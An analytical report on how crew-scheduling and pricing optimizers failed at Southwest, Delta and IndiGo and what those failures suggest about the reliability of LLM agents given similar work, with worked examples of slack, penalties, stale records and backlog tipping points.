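# What Failures of Scheduling and Pricing Optimizers Teach About AI Agents

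## How scheduling and pricing optimizers work, and how LLM agents differ

An optimizer is software that searches for the plan or price that scores best on a stated goal while respecting stated limits. Airlines use optimizers to assign crews to flights, and power grid operators use them to decide which plants run. Related software sets the prices of books and houses. Companies have recently begun to give similar work to agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The older software has had several costly failures, and investigators have published a good deal about why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers, lists as an evidence gap that it is unclear whether research on the reliability of conventional software and earlier AI applies to LLM agents.

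### What goes in and what comes out

An optimizer needs three things. The objective is the quantity it tries to make as large or as small as possible, such as profit or cost. The constraints are the limits a plan must respect. The state record holds the data on how the world stands now, such as where each pilot is and how long that pilot has been on duty. What comes out is a plan, for instance a list that matches crews to flights. If x stands for a candidate plan, the general form is:

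> minimise cost(x) + penalty × violation(x), subject to the hard constraints

A plan must satisfy every hard constraint, and if no plan can, the problem is infeasible. A plan may break a soft constraint, but it is penalized at a set rate. The term violation(x) measures how far plan x oversteps the limit, and the penalty converts that amount into the same units as the cost.

A real model has the same structure but more terms. *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search* (De Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Utrecht University and the airline KLM. Its objective adds up the costs of operating the flights, of moving passengers off a smaller replacement aircraft, and of cancellations, delays and missed connections. Its seven constraints include legal duty and rest times, the certification of crews for each aircraft type, and the requirement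 that every task start where the last one ended. Because of that last constraint, the model cannot move a crew as passengers to an airport where a flight needs them. Yet *Airline recovery problem under disruptions*, a review by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), lists this move among the common repairs, along with delays, cancellations, swaps and reserve crews. When a problem is "infeasible" in the model, people may therefore still know a solution that nobody wrote into it.

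### Three crews and three flights

An invented airline has three crews, A, B and C, and three round trips from its home airport. Flight 1 leaves at 08:00 and returns at 11:00, flight 2 runs from 09:00 to 15:00, and flight 3 from 12:00 to 16:00. A crew's duty starts an hour before its first departure and can last up to ten hours. Crews need half an hour between flights. Calling in a crew costs €1,000, and cancelling a flight costs €10,000.

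In the cheapest plan, crew A flies flights 1 and 3, crew B flies flight 2, and crew C stays at home, out of reach. A more cautious plan is the same, except that C waits at the airport, which costs €600, or the full €1,000 if C has to fly. Crew C is then slack, or spare capacity to handle surprises.

Now a storm delays flight 1, and A lands at 14:00. A could leave on flight 3 at 14:30 and return at 18:30, but A's duty must end at 17:00. B returns at 15:00 and could not finish flight 3 before 19:30, which is past B's limit of 18:00. Without C, no plan flies all three flights legally. If "every flight must operate" is a hard constraint, the problem is infeasible. If the model allows cancellations, the optimizer cancels flight 3. *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (2025) gives the same remedy for an airline that has no legal crew.

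| Plan | Ordinary day | Day of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest: C at home | €2,000 | €12,000, flight 3 cancelled |
| With slack: C on standby | €2,600 | €3,000, C flies flight 3 |

Standby pays for itself if such delays happen on more than one day in sixteen. But if the objective includes only the day's planned costs, the probability of a delay has no effect on the schedule, and the optimizer will always leave C at home.

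Somebody also has to choose the penalty, probably long before the storm, and that choice matters just as much. Suppose the airline makes the duty limit soft, with a penalty of €50 for each minute over it, and counts each minute of delay at €10. If A still flies flight 3, it leaves 150 minutes late and A ends 90 minutes over the limit, for a total of €6,000. That is less than the cost of cancelling, so the optimizer returns a plan that breaks the duty rule. With a penalty of €100 per minute over the limit, the same plan costs €10,500, and the optimizer cancels the flight.

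All of this assumes that the state record is right. If nobody enters A's delay, the record shows A free from 11:30, and the original plan passes every check. The record is then stale, meaning that it no longer matches events, and nobody can carry out the plans based on it. An override, which is a change people make to an optimizer's inputs, limits or output, is often sensible but can have the same effect. If a supervisor phones C and sends the crew to another airport without entering the change, the optimizer still treats C as a reserve.

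### Solving the problem again

Operators solve the problem repeatedly because the state keeps changing. *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* (Schrotenboer, Wenneker and colleagues, 2022) studies the days between the publication of a schedule and its flights, when crew members fall ill or run out of legal hours. The airline solves the problem again after each such event, and a reserve crew used today is unavailable tomorrow. Earlier models usually gave a reserve crew one fixed cost. The paper's model estimates how many crew members the airline is likely to lack on the day of the flights and adds that expected shortfall to the objective, which kept repeated solving from using up the slack. On data from a medium-sized Dutch airline, the change led to fewer cancellations and fewer last-minute alterations.

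Speed is the other difficulty. An airline needs a repaired schedule within a few minutes so that passengers, crews, airports and ground staff hear of it in time to act. De Bruin and colleagues tested their method on KLM's European network of about 500 flights a day. They delayed a quarter of the flights then under way by an average of half an hour, which alone created about 29 overlapping assignments. Earlier methods that repaired aircraft and crew schedules together typically took up to 15 or 20 minutes. The new one takes less than 30 seconds, partly because it tries only changes that could fix a specific problem in the current schedule, such as an overlap or a missed connection. Dense schedules leave little room for legal swaps, so the method also allows overlaps and excess duty hours during the search, but penalizes them more heavily as the search goes on. Most airlines still use tools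 that handle aircraft and crews separately, so a delay that fits the aircraft schedule can push the crew past its legal hours.

### Three kinds of pricing software

Some pricing software follows a fixed rule that reacts to rivals, such as "one per cent below the cheapest competitor". It doesn't search for the best price or forecast demand, so it is an optimizer only in a loose sense. Its prices are limited only by a floor and ceiling, if the seller has entered them.

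A statistical model of house prices, by contrast, learns from past sales what houses of a certain size and location have sold for, and predicts a price for the next one. The prediction always has some error. This matters little when the estimate is only shown on a website, but a company that buys houses at the predicted price can lose money when the prediction is too high.

Electricity markets compute prices and the production plan together. The grid operator's software picks the cheapest set of plants that meets demand without overloading any line (the "dispatch") and derives the price from that solution. Suppose one plant can supply 100 megawatts at €20 per megawatt-hour and another can supply 100 megawatts at €50. If demand is 150 megawatts, the first runs at full capacity, the second supplies the remaining 50, and the price is €50 because one more megawatt-hour would cost that much. If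 demand exceeds 200 megawatts, no dispatch can meet it. The software then typically applies a penalty for unserved demand that officials set in advance, and this penalty can become the price that customers pay.

### How LLM agents differ

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions, chooses an action such as a database query or a message, reads the result and chooses again. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, emphasizes complex goals and limited direct supervision. One of its examples is a scheduling assistant whose customer specifies the requirements for each session.

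Such an agent gets its objective and constraints in prose. A manager at the invented airline might write: "Cover every flight as cheaply as you can, stay within duty hours, and keep a crew spare if possible." The sentence contains an objective, a hard constraint and a soft one, but it doesn't label them or state how much to spend on keeping a spare crew. The model also has no built-in mechanism to enforce limits. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an LLM learns to predict the next piece of text from what came before. A figure the model has made up reads as well as one from a trusted solver.

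Part of the agent's state record is its context, the text in front of it, which consists of instructions, earlier messages and the results of past tool calls. According to Anthropic, models recall details less accurately as the context grows. When the context nears its maximum length, the agent's software may replace it with a summary, and a summary that cuts too much can lose a detail that matters later. An agent can therefore work from stale state, such as a reading it took an hour ago, even when the airline's database is correct.

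An LLM agent's output can also vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which engineers sent one model the same request 1,000 times, at a setting where it should always pick the most likely next piece of text, and got 80 different answers. The number of other requests on the server changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and the resulting small rounding differences can change which word the model picks. After the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. This kind of variation can therefore be removed. It also doesn't cleanly separate agents from optimizers, because KLM's method makes random moves as it searches.

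Variation in success is more troubling. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, although they handled failing tools and altered data formats well. The newest models handled rewording only modestly better. Rewording doesn't affect a conventional optimizer, because it doesn't take natural-language instructions as input.

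An optimizer also reads only its state record. If crew C has left for another airport, an agent with access to the supervisor's messages could find that out, but the optimizer will not have this information until someone updates the record.

Many agents combine the two approaches by calling an optimizer as a tool, so the LLM takes over much of the job of the person who used to operate it. Rojas and colleagues recommend that the LLM interpret the request, a trusted solver do the calculation, and a separate check decide whether to release the result. They tested this design against an unaided LLM on scheduling electric-car charging. The unaided LLM exceeded the site's 50-kilowatt limit and left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much energy undelivered as the agent with the solver, which broke no hard physical constraint on any of the 20 test days. An agent with a solver can still make errors before or after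 the calculation, for example by loading the wrong case or leaving a violation out of its summary. Rojas and colleagues also distinguish tools that only read data from tools that change something, such as a schedule or a market bid, and recommend simulation, rule checks or human approval before an agent uses the second kind.

### Three failure patterns and six cases

Brittle constraints are limits or assumptions that fail abruptly when conditions change. In the airline example without standby, crew A can land 30 minutes late at no cost. If it lands 90 minutes late, flight 3 leaves an hour behind schedule, which costs €600. One more minute of delay would break the duty limit and force a cancellation, which costs €10,000.

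A cascading recovery failure occurs when attempts to repair a disruption create more work than they remove. The workload can grow suddenly, as a simple model shows. If each repair causes r new problems on average, one disruption leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) repairs in total. That is two repairs when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9, and the number grows without limit once r reaches 1. A stale state record raises r because repairs based on it assign people who are somewhere else.

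Opaque overrides are changes that are not recorded in the software or not visible to the people who rely on its output. One example is the supervisor's phone call to crew C. Another is a price that someone has adjusted by hand, if the people who use it believe it is the model's estimate.

This report tests whether these patterns carry over by examining six failures of the older software: the breakdown at Southwest Airlines in December 2022, IndiGo's cancellations in December 2025, the runaway prices of two Amazon booksellers in 2011, the collapse of the home-buying business Zillow Offers in 2021, California's blackouts of August 2020 and the Texas power crisis of February 2021. It uses these cases because each left a public record, whether an official inquiry, company filings or prices that an outsider wrote down, so readers can check the explanation of what went wrong.

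That criterion also makes them a biased sample. Nobody opens an inquiry when an optimizer works or when a company quietly absorbs a small loss, so famous failures can't be used to estimate how often optimizers fail. Collections of agent failures have the same limitation. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those, or 24%, did real harm. But a single security website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm, and without the ten largest sources the share rises to 40%. The paper stresses that the percentage reflects who publishes what. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly advises that the incident reports aviation personnel send to NASA are generally unsuitable for measuring distributions or trends but can be very effective for identifying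 hazards.

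## Southwest Airlines, December 2022: crew reassignment fell behind events

Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over the Christmas holiday of 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The pilots' union counts 16,700 cancelled flights. A winter storm hit every airline that week, and most recovered fairly quickly. Southwest had aircraft and, by the union's account, enough pilots, but it could not match pilots to aircraft because its record of crew locations was out of date.

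The fullest accounts are two testimonies from a US Senate hearing in February 2023, both titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. Watterson (2023) spoke for the company as its chief operating officer, and Murray (2023) spoke for the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association as its president. They agree on most of the events but disagree about the cause.

### From the storm to the reset

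Southwest normally prepares for bad weather by cancelling flights in batches well before departure, which gives schedulers time to reassign crews. It tried to do so this time. On 20 December managers told the union that Chicago Midway might close altogether and that Denver would lose some flights, and they expected to have time to deal with both. The weather was worse than forecast. On the night of the 21st Denver had whiteout conditions and a temperature of −22 °C. Southwest struggled with its de-icing equipment, and the cold affected the jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. The airline cancelled almost its whole schedule at Denver, its largest station, from that evening until the morning of the 23rd. At Midway, its second largest, it did the same from midday on the 22nd until the end of the 23rd.

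Both airports are also crew bases, where crews begin and end their work. Southwest had eleven bases, and these two accounted for a quarter of its flight crews. A crew usually gets a three-day assignment, or pairing, that takes it around the network. If it can't leave Denver on the first morning, later flights in the pairing also lose their crew, perhaps between cities the storm never reached. Schedulers can fill some of these gaps by sending the crew out later to rejoin its pairing or by using reserve crews from other bases, but with two large bases shut for more than a day, there were too many gaps to fill.

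From the 22nd, cancellations came late and in quick succession. Schedulers had already planned the next day around the delays they knew of, and according to Murray they had to start again. The storm then moved east and caused similar trouble at other airports. Communication between the network control centre, the stations and the crew schedulers got worse, and Watterson blames this for the last-minute cancellations. Over the Christmas weekend the crew schedulers told the dispatchers that they could take no more enquiries. Crews who phoned in spent hours on hold. Many had no hotel room, because the system that books crew hotels couldn't handle so many late changes. Crews who had not rested could not take the next flights. Murray estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours.

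By Christmas Day the weather was easing and competitors were restoring their schedules, as Fortune (2022) reported, but hundreds of Southwest flights still had no crew. On the 26th the airline stopped trying to repair its existing schedule. It cancelled two-thirds of its flights for 27 to 29 December, leaving about 1,500 departures a day compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, according to Southwest Airlines' *Final Summary and Action Plan* (2023). Staff used the three days to reposition crews and aircraft, and on the 30th Southwest flew a full schedule with few problems. Murray counts 517 empty flights during the episode, many of them on routes where the airline had cancelled passenger flights. Southwest put the total cost at about $825 million, more than half of it lost revenue, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023).

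### Two optimizers with people in between

Southwest's dispatchers handle delays and cancellations with an in-house optimizer called the "Baker". It re-plans the routes of aircraft and passengers but, Murray says, takes little account of crews. A second optimizer, GE Aerospace's "Crew Optimization", which employees call SkySolver, assigns pilots and flight attendants to flights. It solves for the two groups separately, and its solutions can conflict with the Baker's plan. Airlines commonly use separate optimizers for aircraft and crews.

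The weak point was the manual work between the two. Bob Jordan, Southwest's chief executive, explained in an interview for Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here* that SkySolver could only find crews for future flights. If a late cancellation had already broken a crew's assignment, somebody had to sort that out by hand and enter the result before the software could plan the crew's next flights. On most days this is presumably a small job. During the storm it became part of a loop:

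1. Southwest cancelled a flight shortly before departure, and the crew was no longer where the plan required.
2. A scheduler had to correct the crew's record by hand, often after a phone call.
3. Changes arrived faster than schedulers could enter them, so the record went stale.
4. SkySolver could not reassign crews from a stale record, and more flights had no crew.
5. Southwest cancelled those flights as well, again at short notice, which created more work at step 2.

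Jordan told Axios that the technology was trying to solve problems "that were already in the past" (*Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation*, 2023).

Meanwhile, pilots who could have flown were travelling as passengers. Murray puts their number at between 1,000 and 2,500 a day. One pilot spent five days travelling only as a passenger and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. In some cases Southwest could not even assign pilots to operate a flight they were already booked on as passengers. The solution was obvious, but the airline had no quick way to put it into the schedule.

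Some of the trouble came from decisions that no software made. To save money, Murray says, managers used reserve pilots before they offered open flights to volunteers at overtime rates, and they reversed the order only on 23 December. The airline had therefore spent part of its slack by the time the late cancellations multiplied. (Rosters with too little slack are the centre of the IndiGo case of 2025.)

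### How a backlog can outgrow the storm

An invented example shows why the schedulers might fail to catch up even in good weather. Suppose they can process 300 crew changes an hour and 200 new ones arrive. Some of the changes they process are already out of date, because a flight has moved again or a crew has run out of legal hours, and somebody must redo them. If f is the fraction to be redone, then:

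> useful capacity = 300 × (1 − f) changes an hour

When f is 10%, the schedulers complete 270 changes an hour and any backlog shrinks. When f is one third, they complete exactly 200. If f rises above one third, the backlog grows, even though the number of new changes is normal and everyone is working as fast as before.

The earlier formula for cascading repairs, 1/(1 − r), gives the same threshold. When r is one third, each change takes 1.5 attempts on average, so 200 changes an hour require 300 attempts, the most the schedulers can manage. People with limited time therefore fall behind long before r reaches 1.

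In practice f depends on the backlog, since a change that has waited longer is more likely to be out of date. Suppose f rises by ten percentage points for every hour of waiting, and the schedulers take changes in order of arrival. A backlog of 1,000 means a wait of three hours and twenty minutes, at which f is one third. A backlog smaller than 1,000 then clears by itself, while a larger one keeps growing. Now suppose a storm raises the rate of new changes to 400 an hour, and the rate later drops back to 200.

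| Length of storm | Backlog when it ends | 12 hours later | 24 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 949 | 839 | 495 |
| 8 hours | 1,144 | 1,451 | 2,414 |

After the shorter storm, the schedulers clear the backlog in about 31 hours. After the longer one, they fall further behind, and within about 28 hours every change they process is out of date.

Cancelling flights in advance helps by reducing new changes, but the longer the airline waits, the more it has to cut. Twelve hours after the longer storm, useful capacity is down to 155 changes an hour, and cutting new changes by just under a quarter would stop the backlog from growing. After 24 hours, capacity is down to 59 changes an hour, and the cut must exceed 70%. Southwest announced its reset three days after Denver had reopened. The example also leaves out a drawback of the reset, which according to Murray broke still more crew assignments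 at first because managers chose which flights to cancel without having dispatchers check which crews were available.

Neither Watterson nor Murray gives a real value for f, so the example can show only that such a tipping point is possible. In the example, an LLM agent that entered 600 changes an hour instead of 300 would raise the tipping point from a backlog of 1,000 to one of 4,000, and the eight-hour storm would leave no backlog. This advantage depends on the agent having up-to-date information. An agent that reassigned crews quickly from an hour-old list of their locations would raise f, and somebody would have to redo some of the extra changes.

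### Metastable failures

Computer scientists have studied the same behaviour in large computer systems. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) proposed a framework for metastable failures, in which a trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a self-sustaining loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues) then identified 22 cases in public incident reports, including at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade.

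The standard example is the retry storm. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. If a request goes unanswered for four steps, the sender repeats it. The server catches up after a brief surge in requests, but during a longer one repeated requests fill the queue, and the server spends its capacity on requests it has already answered. The backlog then grows without limit, even though original requests have returned to 30 per step.

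Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to components that each work well alone but disrupt one another during recovery. Southwest's two planning processes fit that description reasonably well. When dispatchers repaired the aircraft schedule, they moved crews out of position, and when crews were missing, the airline cancelled flights, which disrupted the aircraft schedule again.

The usual remedy for a retry storm is to turn customers away, which is roughly what Southwest did. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the order of work often matters more, and that a server can avoid the failure by answering original requests before repeated ones. The same is true in the invented example. If the schedulers always took the newest change first, none of the 200 new ones would go stale, and 100 attempts an hour would remain for the old ones. Each old change would need at most two attempts,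 one to find that it was out of date and one to redo it immediately, so the schedulers could clear a backlog of 2,414 in about two days without cancelling a flight. A real airline could not do this so neatly, because crew changes depend on one another and some of the oldest entries concern people stranded without a hotel.

A theory of computer servers can plausibly apply to an airline. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the first paper on the theory, criticized it for overstating its novelty because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. One objection to applying the theory to Southwest is that the trigger, winter weather, was still disrupting airports farther east after Denver and Midway reopened, so some of the later backlog was new. But competitors were recovering by Christmas Day, so the weather is unlikely to explain most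 of it. Ending the disruption also took a drastic reset, as is common in metastable failures of computer systems.

If the diagnosis is right, an airline could look for its tipping point before the next storm. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with simulations to predict the conditions that make a computer service vulnerable to such failures.

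### What the company and the union each explain

Murray blames years of neglect. The union had warned since 2014 that crew scheduling was failing, and it counts nearly a dozen smaller breakdowns over 15 years. The closest precedent was in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost Southwest $75 million. In November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that the airline might be one thunderstorm away from a complete meltdown. Southwest announced $430 million in dividends two weeks before the December storm.

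Watterson told the Senate that the crew software "didn't stop working". He said the number of late changes overwhelmed the schedulers, and the software could not do its job without updated records. Jordan went further and told Axios that "it wasn't a technology event".

The company's account explains the timing better. With the same software, Southwest had completed 99.1% of its flights in the fourth quarter before the storm, its best result in several years. The new factor was losing its two largest stations at once. Southwest may also have been unlucky with the wind. Cranky Flier points out that the main runways at O'Hare, where United has its Chicago hub, were almost in line with the wind, while those at Midway probably had a stronger crosswind.

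The union's account better explains why Southwest was so poorly prepared for a problem it had already faced in 2021. Managers partly conceded the point at the time. Watterson wrote to staff on 26 December that the airline's technology could not match the available crews with the available aircraft. The next day, the vice president of crew scheduling wrote that the company had been "long aware of the limitations of our current tools", as The Air Current reported. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to describe the software. SkySolver ran throughout but lacked a function that Southwest turned out to need.

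Murray adds that other airlines used the same product during the storm without trouble, and concludes that Southwest's outdated practices and patchwork of systems were at fault. But the other airlines' backlogs may have stayed too small for them to notice that the software can't clear a large one. GE later developed a tool for working through broken crew schedules, and Southwest says the tool is meant for other airlines too, which suggests that they had the same limitation but had not yet run into it.

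The union and the airline both had interests to protect. Cranky Flier, which tends to discount union statements because of contract negotiations, also notes that Watterson had worked for a dozen years at Oliver Wyman, the consultancy Southwest hired to review the failure. Southwest's summary of its own and the consultants' findings lists three root causes: too little winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor communication between departments.

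No regulator has decided between the accounts. The U.S. Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million for slow refunds, missing or inaccurate flight notices and inadequate customer service. The fine was 30 times the department's previous record for a consumer protection case. The department also investigated whether Southwest had sold an unrealistic schedule, but closed that investigation without making a finding. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 432* lists the case as a failure of the crew-scheduling software, SkySolver, to recover from cancellations. That description is too narrow, because SkySolver depended on a record that people could no longer keep up to date.

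### Repairs since 2022

During the crisis, Southwest retrained more than 100 employees from other departments to clear crew changes by hand, and it kept them as a reserve team. It called up 25 of them in January 2023, when the federal system that sends safety notices to pilots failed, but did not need them. By March 2023 the airline had also upgraded SkySolver to work through a backlog of broken assignments, closing what it described to investors as a "functional gap" (Southwest Airlines, 2023).

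Other changes address the delay in updating records. Southwest could already notify crews automatically, but Jordan said that requiring crews to acknowledge changes electronically would probably mean amending their union contracts. He later told The Points Guy that no airline could employ enough schedulers to handle such a crisis by phone, and that electronic acknowledgement was coming. The airline also put network planning and daily operations under one senior manager and added the number of open crew assignments to its warning dashboard. In the queue example, the reserve team and the new software raise capacity, electronic messages shorten the wait, and the dashboard could prompt a smaller and earlier round of cancellations.

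The U.S. Department of Transportation has accepted some of this spending in place of a fine. Only $35 million of the original penalty was payable in cash. Southwest received credit for the rest, $72 million for a voucher scheme for future passengers and $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given out. In December 2025 the department's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the cash because Southwest had invested $112.4 million in its operations control centre, partly in optimizers that help aircraft and crew schedules recover. Among the ten largest US carriers, the airline had risen from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed, which the department attributes to the investment. But these rankings mostly reflect ordinary days, so they show little about how the new tools would perform in another storm that closes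 two large bases.

### Delta's crew-tracking trouble, July 2024

Delta Air Lines had a similar crisis with a different trigger. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that Delta cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United, and that Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million.

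Delta's crew software, unlike Southwest's, did go down, and restarting it did not end the trouble. The chief executive wrote in *An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* that a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. Technicians had it running again by Monday the 22nd, but Delta's chief information officer told employees that "we have a catch-up to do" and that new issues kept arising (Koenig, 2024, *Delta still hasn't totally recovered from the CrowdStrike outage*). Delta said it had enough crews, but the system for matching them to flights needed the most manual work. On the 23rd, Delta Air Lines' *Delta teams make progress to restore operation* reported that the backlog in the crew-tracking queue had fallen by 75% in 36 hours. Operations were back to normal on the 25th, four days after most other carriers had nearly recovered (Webster,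 2024, *Southwest's crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta*).

Delta's backlog outlasted the outage but shrank once the tool was running again. It is unclear whether stale crew records played the same part as at Southwest, because the public evidence is thinner and comes mostly from Delta. Microsoft disputed Delta's account in a letter that Axios covered in *Delta, CrowdStrike and Microsoft mired in legal blame game* (2024). Microsoft said Delta had refused its help, probably because IBM or another company serviced the crew system. The Department of Transportation closed its investigation in November 2025, satisfied with Delta's refunds, baggage help and assistance to passengers with disabilities. As of June 2026, Delta and CrowdStrike were still suing each other over who was to blame.

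## IndiGo, December 2025: tightly optimized rosters met a new rest rule

IndiGo, which operates about two-thirds of India's domestic flights, ran out of pilots who could legally take the next flight, whereas Southwest and Delta had lost track of crews they had. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the airline cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from 3 to 5 December 2025, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. The main trigger was a rule meant to reduce pilot fatigue. Its strictest part had taken effect a month earlier, and IndiGo had known of it for almost two years.

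### The revised duty rules

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued the rules in January 2024 and wanted airlines to comply by 1 June. It repeated that deadline to the airlines' federation, according to The Pioneer's *DGCA sticks to June 1 deadline for revised flight duty norms*. But a revision in March let airlines stay on the 2019 rules until the regulator had approved their individual schemes, according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation. Pilots' associations were meanwhile pressing their case in court, and on 24 February 2025 the Delhi High Court held the regulator to its promise to bring in 15 clauses by 1 July and the other seven by 1 November (*Indian Commercial Pilots Association versus UOI and Ors*).

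The new values below come from a draft of the rule, DGCA's *Duty Period, Flight Duty Period, Flight Time Limitations and Prescribed Rest Periods*. The old values come from the regulator's January 2024 statement, which Manupatra and Lokmat Times reproduced.

| | Old value | New value | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rest | 36 hours | 48 hours | 1 July 2025 |
| Definition of night | 00:00 to 05:00 | 00:00 to 06:00 | 1 November 2025 |
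| Landings in a duty that touches the night | 6 | 2 | 1 November 2025 |

A duty that overlaps the night is also limited to eight hours of flying and ten hours of flight duty. In the draft, the landing cap applies to any 24 hours and only to duties that overlap the night, but it counts every landing in such a duty, including those before midnight. Many news reports got the cap wrong. Outlook Business' *IndiGo Flight Cancellations & DGCA's FDTL Rules* (2025), for example, describes it as a limit per roster period.

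Under the rule, pilots also may not fly "for more than two consecutive nights except once within a period of 168 hours". This could mean a pilot may exceed two nights in a row once a week, or that even two in a row are allowed only once a week. Someone has to choose a reading before an optimizer can apply the clause, and an LLM agent working from the text could choose the wrong one.

The longer night also affects the first flights of the morning. A crew that reports at 05:30 for a 06:30 departure used to start a day duty, but under the draft it starts a night duty and can land only twice. A delay can also change which limit applies. If a crew with four flights is due to finish at 23:30 but runs an hour late, its duty extends into the night, and it has already used its two landings before the last flight. The draft allows extra duty hours for unforeseen events, but an extra landing only if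 a flight has to divert. The Core describes the same problem and says that when a late-evening flight ran past the limit, the airline would normally have to cancel it or find another crew.

### From small delays to 706 flights a day

The longer weekly rest caused little trouble in July. In November, with the night limits in force, IndiGo reported 1,232 cancellations and attributed 755 of them to crew shortages and the duty rules. It was also flying a new winter schedule, for which the regulator had approved 6% more departures than for the summer schedule.

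At the start of December, problems with check-in systems coincided with winter weather and crowded airports, according to Outlook Business. Flights ran late, so crews missed their handovers and their next flights had no crew either. IndiGo began to cancel flights in advance to prevent something worse, much as Southwest had done. The aviation minister told parliament that IndiGo operated only 706 flights on 5 December (Naidu, *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*), compared with a normal 2,000 to 2,300.

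The regulator appointed a four-member committee, which named "over-optimisation of operations" as a primary cause, along with poor preparation for the rules and weaknesses in software support and management. According to The Tribune, the committee criticized an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation of crew, aircraft and network resources". IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximize duty periods and left little time for recovery. It also relied heavily on moving crews as passengers and on switching aircraft between flights. Both practices help fill gaps on a normal day, but they use up slack. Under the duty rules, time spent travelling as a passenger counts as duty, and switching aircraft can pass one flight's delay on to another.

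### How optimization used up the slack

An optimizer that minimizes planned crew costs tends to fill duties almost to the legal limit, as in the three-crew example, where it left crew C at home. A short delay or a new rule can break such a roster. If the limit falls from six landings a night to two, only rosters that already had two or fewer stay legal. An LLM agent told to get the most out of every crew would probably produce the same kind of roster, because the objective creates the pressure to fill duties.

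The draft rule directs airlines to keep an "adequate buffer margin" when they plan rosters and to treat its limits as "outer limits". But it doesn't specify how large the margin should be, and an optimizer can't enforce an "adequate" margin until someone sets a number.

If an airline has 100 captains on duty one night and each flight needs one captain, they can cover 600 flights at six landings each. A cap of two landings each would cut that to 200, and the airline would need 300 captains to fly the original 600.

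Few airlines would see their needs triple, because most duties don't touch the night and most night duties never had six landings. If s is the share of duties that touch the night and L is the average number of landings in them before the change (at least two), then:

> extra duties needed, as a share of all duties = s × (L/2 − 1)

Suppose the airline has 1,000 captains' duties a day, 100 of which include night hours. If those 100 average six landings each, the airline needs 200 more duties, or 20%. If they average three, it needs 50 more, or 5%. Planners can lower the number further by moving some flights out of the night.

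Even a 5% increase in required duties can cause cancellations at an airline that seems to have enough captains. Suppose 1,100 captains are available on a given day for the 1,050 duties now required, so average utilization is 95% and 50 captains are spare. Only 130 of the 1,100 can take a night duty, because the others are about to fly a day duty, have just flown one, or have reached their limit of consecutive nights.

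| | Captains available | Duties required | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 970 | 900 | 70 spare |
| Night | 130 | 150 | 20 short |
| Total | 1,100 | 1,050 | 50 spare |

The airline has to cancel 40 of its 300 night flights, and in the morning some aircraft are at the wrong airport. It could move some of the 70 spare captains to nights, but that takes planning. The draft requires at least 12 hours of rest before a flight duty and tells airlines to publish rosters for at least seven days. A manager who looks only at the bottom row would see no reason to start planning.

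### Too few pilots, poor rosters, bad software or a bet?

IndiGo explained to the regulator that it needed more crew than it had anticipated, TaxTMI reports. The Federation of Indian Pilots agreed there was a shortage but blamed the airline for it, citing years of lean staffing and a hiring freeze despite two years' notice, according to Storyboard18.

The published numbers suggest a modest shortage of pilots. In October 2025 IndiGo required 2,186 captains and 1,948 first officers. It told the regulator that on 10 February 2026 it would need 2,280 captains and 2,050 first officers for its Airbus aircraft, and would have 2,400 and 2,240 (Pune Now's *IndiGo Operations Stabilize Following December Crisis* (2026)). If both sets of figures cover the same fleet, the requirement grew by only 4% to 5%. But by then the authorities had cut the winter schedule by 10%. If the need for pilots is proportional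 to the number of flights, the full schedule would have required about 2,530 captains, and IndiGo would still have been about 130 captains short in February.

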